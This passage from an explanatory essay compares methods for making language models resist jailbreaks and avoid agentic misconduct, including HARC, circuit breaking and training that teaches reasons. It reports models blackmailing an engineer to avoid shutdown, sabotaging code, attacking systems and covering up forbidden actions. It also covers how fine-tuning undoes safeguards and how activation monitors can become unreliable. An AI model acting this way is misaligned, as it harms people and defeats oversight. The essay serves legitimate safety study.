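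| HARC | 9.2%, 13.3% | 3.5%, 2.6% | 67.0, 71.7 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5%, 26.0% | 10.0%, 5.7% | 66.0, 71.1 |

HARC had the best balance overall, and it made both models refuse fewer of these harmless questions than before. Circuit breaking came close on Llama but hardly worked on Qwen. Its failure on Qwen may reflect a weakness of the method or how well the researchers had tuned it for that model. Adding DPO to HARC helped Llama resist jailbreaks but left Qwen about twice as vulnerable to them as HARC alone did.

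HARC's advantage over supervised fine-tuning may not come entirely from its coupling losses. The researchers trained both on the same data to isolate the effect of those losses, but only HARC also had a penalty for changing predictions on harmless conversations. That penalty directly discourages new refusals of harmless requests and the loss of general ability, the areas where plain fine-tuning did worst, so it could account for much of HARC's advantage there.

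HARC also worked on larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, it cut the success rates of three of the four attacks to below 1% and that of the code disguise from 68.8% to 24.2%. However, a fine-tuning attack with about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo its effect. *HARC* attributes this to the method changing only two directions, which spares the model's other abilities but is easier to reverse than a change spread through the residual stream. This weakness matters mainly for models whose weights anyone can download.

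The code disguise was the attack that HARC did least to stop in the smaller models. Its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The researchers' explanation is that activations on these prompts are nearly perpendicular to both directions, leaving the coupling loss almost nothing to amplify. The formula implies otherwise. The gradient of the cosine similarity between an activation $h$ and a direction of length 1 has length

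$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2}}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which is greatest when the two are perpendicular. If the training had included such prompts, the loss would have pushed on them as hard as it ever does. A simpler explanation is that the training requests contained nothing much like disguised code, so what the model learned from them did not carry over. In that case the remedy is the one in the second row of the first table: more varied examples, including this kind of disguise.

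### Training that teaches reasons

Developers can also change which situations a model's training carries over to by changing what the examples teach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic on a different kind of harm. In 2025 the company had reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The dilemmas gave the model a goal, some tools and an unethical way to achieve the goal.

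The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas that resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. This lowered the model's average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved as well in these responses as in the earlier ones, but it also discussed its values and obligations. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

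In a third set of examples, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, rather than facing a dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broad automated audit of its behaviour, which training on the dilemmas had not done. The most important step in preparing the advice was a final rewrite of each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%.

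In separate experiments, the researchers trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning.

These results are good evidence that some safety training carries over to situations far from its examples. They are weaker evidence that the reasons caused this, because the better responses may have differed in other ways, such as tone or how closely they followed the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

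The experiments also do not show which internal failure the training repaired, because nobody measured activations. In one transcript from before the training, a model wrote that using a man's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but called the matter a grey area and put its assigned goal first. After training on the advice, a model considered the same threat and rejected it as unethical. The model without this training had apparently recognised the problem and gone ahead anyway, which fits the activation explanation, though written reasoning is an unreliable record of what a network computes.

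### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious approach, training on cases like the test, generalised badly. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues' better methods reduced the problem on older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey was writing after incidents in which Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they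 were not allowed to take. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes failures in leading models that the blackmail tests would not have caught, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks. An agent can improve a score step by step only when someone has worked out what to measure, and for failures like the ones Lindsey describes, that often happens only after the failure has occurred.

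### The costs of each remedy

A remedy can also make a model less useful by making it refuse harmless requests, and the size of the loss depends on how many such requests the model receives. In a hypothetical mix of 100 jailbreak attempts and 900 harmless questions that sound alarming, at the rates measured for Llama, DPO would let through about 7 harmful answers and refuse about 439 of the harmless questions. HARC would let through about 9 and refuse about 32. DPO would therefore prevent two or three more harmful answers than HARC but wrongly refuse about 400 more questions. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if each of those answers could help someone make a weapon, but not if they are insults.

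XSTest is a limited measure of how often a model refuses harmless requests. Zou and colleagues included it in the ordinary training text on which circuit breaking should leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a model trained on their data may do well on those questions without being better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones elsewhere. HARC with DPO refused slightly fewer XSTest questions than the original Llama, but its refusal rate on another set of harmless requests rose from 7.4% to 19.5%.

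Removing facts has a different drawback, because doctors, chemists and security engineers need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered health questions, but mostly wrongly. The removable modules that Anthropic has studied would serve people with a legitimate need better, because a developer can switch the knowledge on for them. The developer would then have to decide whom to trust with it.

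Methods that set targets for activations carry a further risk, because a model can meet the target without behaving better. In HARC's measurements, the rewriting attack raised the refusal signal on the prompt, but the untrained model answered anyway. On such a prompt, the refusal term of HARC's loss would already be small or zero before any training. The "uncensored" model DarkIdol likewise answered nearly every harmful request, although its activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. HARC guards against this risk by also training the model to write refusals, but a developer who watched only the coupling losses could be misled about how the model behaves.

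Such training may also make monitors that read activations less reliable. Lindsey reports growing concern that the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes these monitors more valuable. They are useful partly because the model hasn't been trained to produce particular readings. Once training has raised activation along a direction for harmful requests and lowered it for harmless ones, a request with a low reading may be harmless, or may only be unlike the harmful requests in the training data. After HARC's training, for example, the disguised code still looked harmless along both directions and still often succeeded. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

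### Whether a successful remedy confirms the diagnosis

HARC is based on the assumption that models fail because recognizing a harmful request doesn't always lead them to refuse it. It reduced jailbreaks by more than three quarters, but this doesn't prove the assumption, because the method could have worked for other reasons.

How much a success should count depends on how likely it was under the other explanations. Suppose that a researcher thinks a weak connection and weak recognition equally likely to be behind a set of jailbreaks. Suppose also that the remedy would work 90% of the time if the connection is weak and 80% of the time if recognition is. After a success, the probability of a weak connection is

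$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53.$$

The remedy's success raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 53%. If the remedy would have worked only 10% of the time under weak recognition, its success would have raised that confidence to 90%.

HARC's success would be weak evidence about why a model gave harmful answers. Its losses strengthen both the harm signal and the refusal signal and also train the model to write refusals, so it should help whichever was weak. Circuit breaking is even less informative because it disrupts the answer as the model writes it. It would work on a model that failed to detect the harm, one that detected it but answered anyway, or one that had never learned to refuse.

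Coupling should do little for requests whose harm the model does not register. HARC did least against the code disguise, which lowers both signals, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because methods without coupling showed the same weakness. On Llama, the code disguise was also the most successful attack after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, circuit breaking and RepBend. After supervised fine-tuning it worked in 45.5% of cases, more often than before. The pattern probably reflects how far the disguise lies from ordinary training data.

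HARC applies coupling to both the prompt and the reply, on the reasoning that coupling on the prompt alone would be insufficient because some attacks hide the harm until the model begins to write. But versions trained with only the prompt losses or only the reply losses each reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method. Using both mainly lowered over-refusal. Coupling during the reply may still be worthwhile, but these results do not support the original reason for it.

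Kutasov and colleagues also infer the cause of misconduct from what reduced it. They considered whether Claude misbehaved because rewards encouraged it, because of training on other abilities, or because gaps in safety training left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third explanation, partly because filling the gaps helped, but extra safety training might have helped whichever explanation was right. Misconduct also kept falling during reinforcement learning, which they treat as evidence against the first explanation. But that run used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is a weak test of whether training on other abilities was to blame. Their best evidence comes from changing one detail of a scenario rather than the training. When the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved more, as one would expect if safety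 training had linked good conduct to a character called Claude and the model otherwise drew on older stories about AI.

The post *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* warns that steering or RLHF may fix the symptoms on examples like those in training and miss the underlying cause. For jailbreaks, researchers could test this by sorting the prompts into those that leave the harm signal at full strength and those that lower it. A method that only repairs the connection between that signal and refusal should work on the first group and fail on the second, while more varied safety examples should help the second group most. The test would also need a control version of the method, trained on the same data with the same penalties but with a random direction in place of the harmfulness direction. If the control worked as well, the improvement would have come from the extra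 training and not from connecting harm to refusal.
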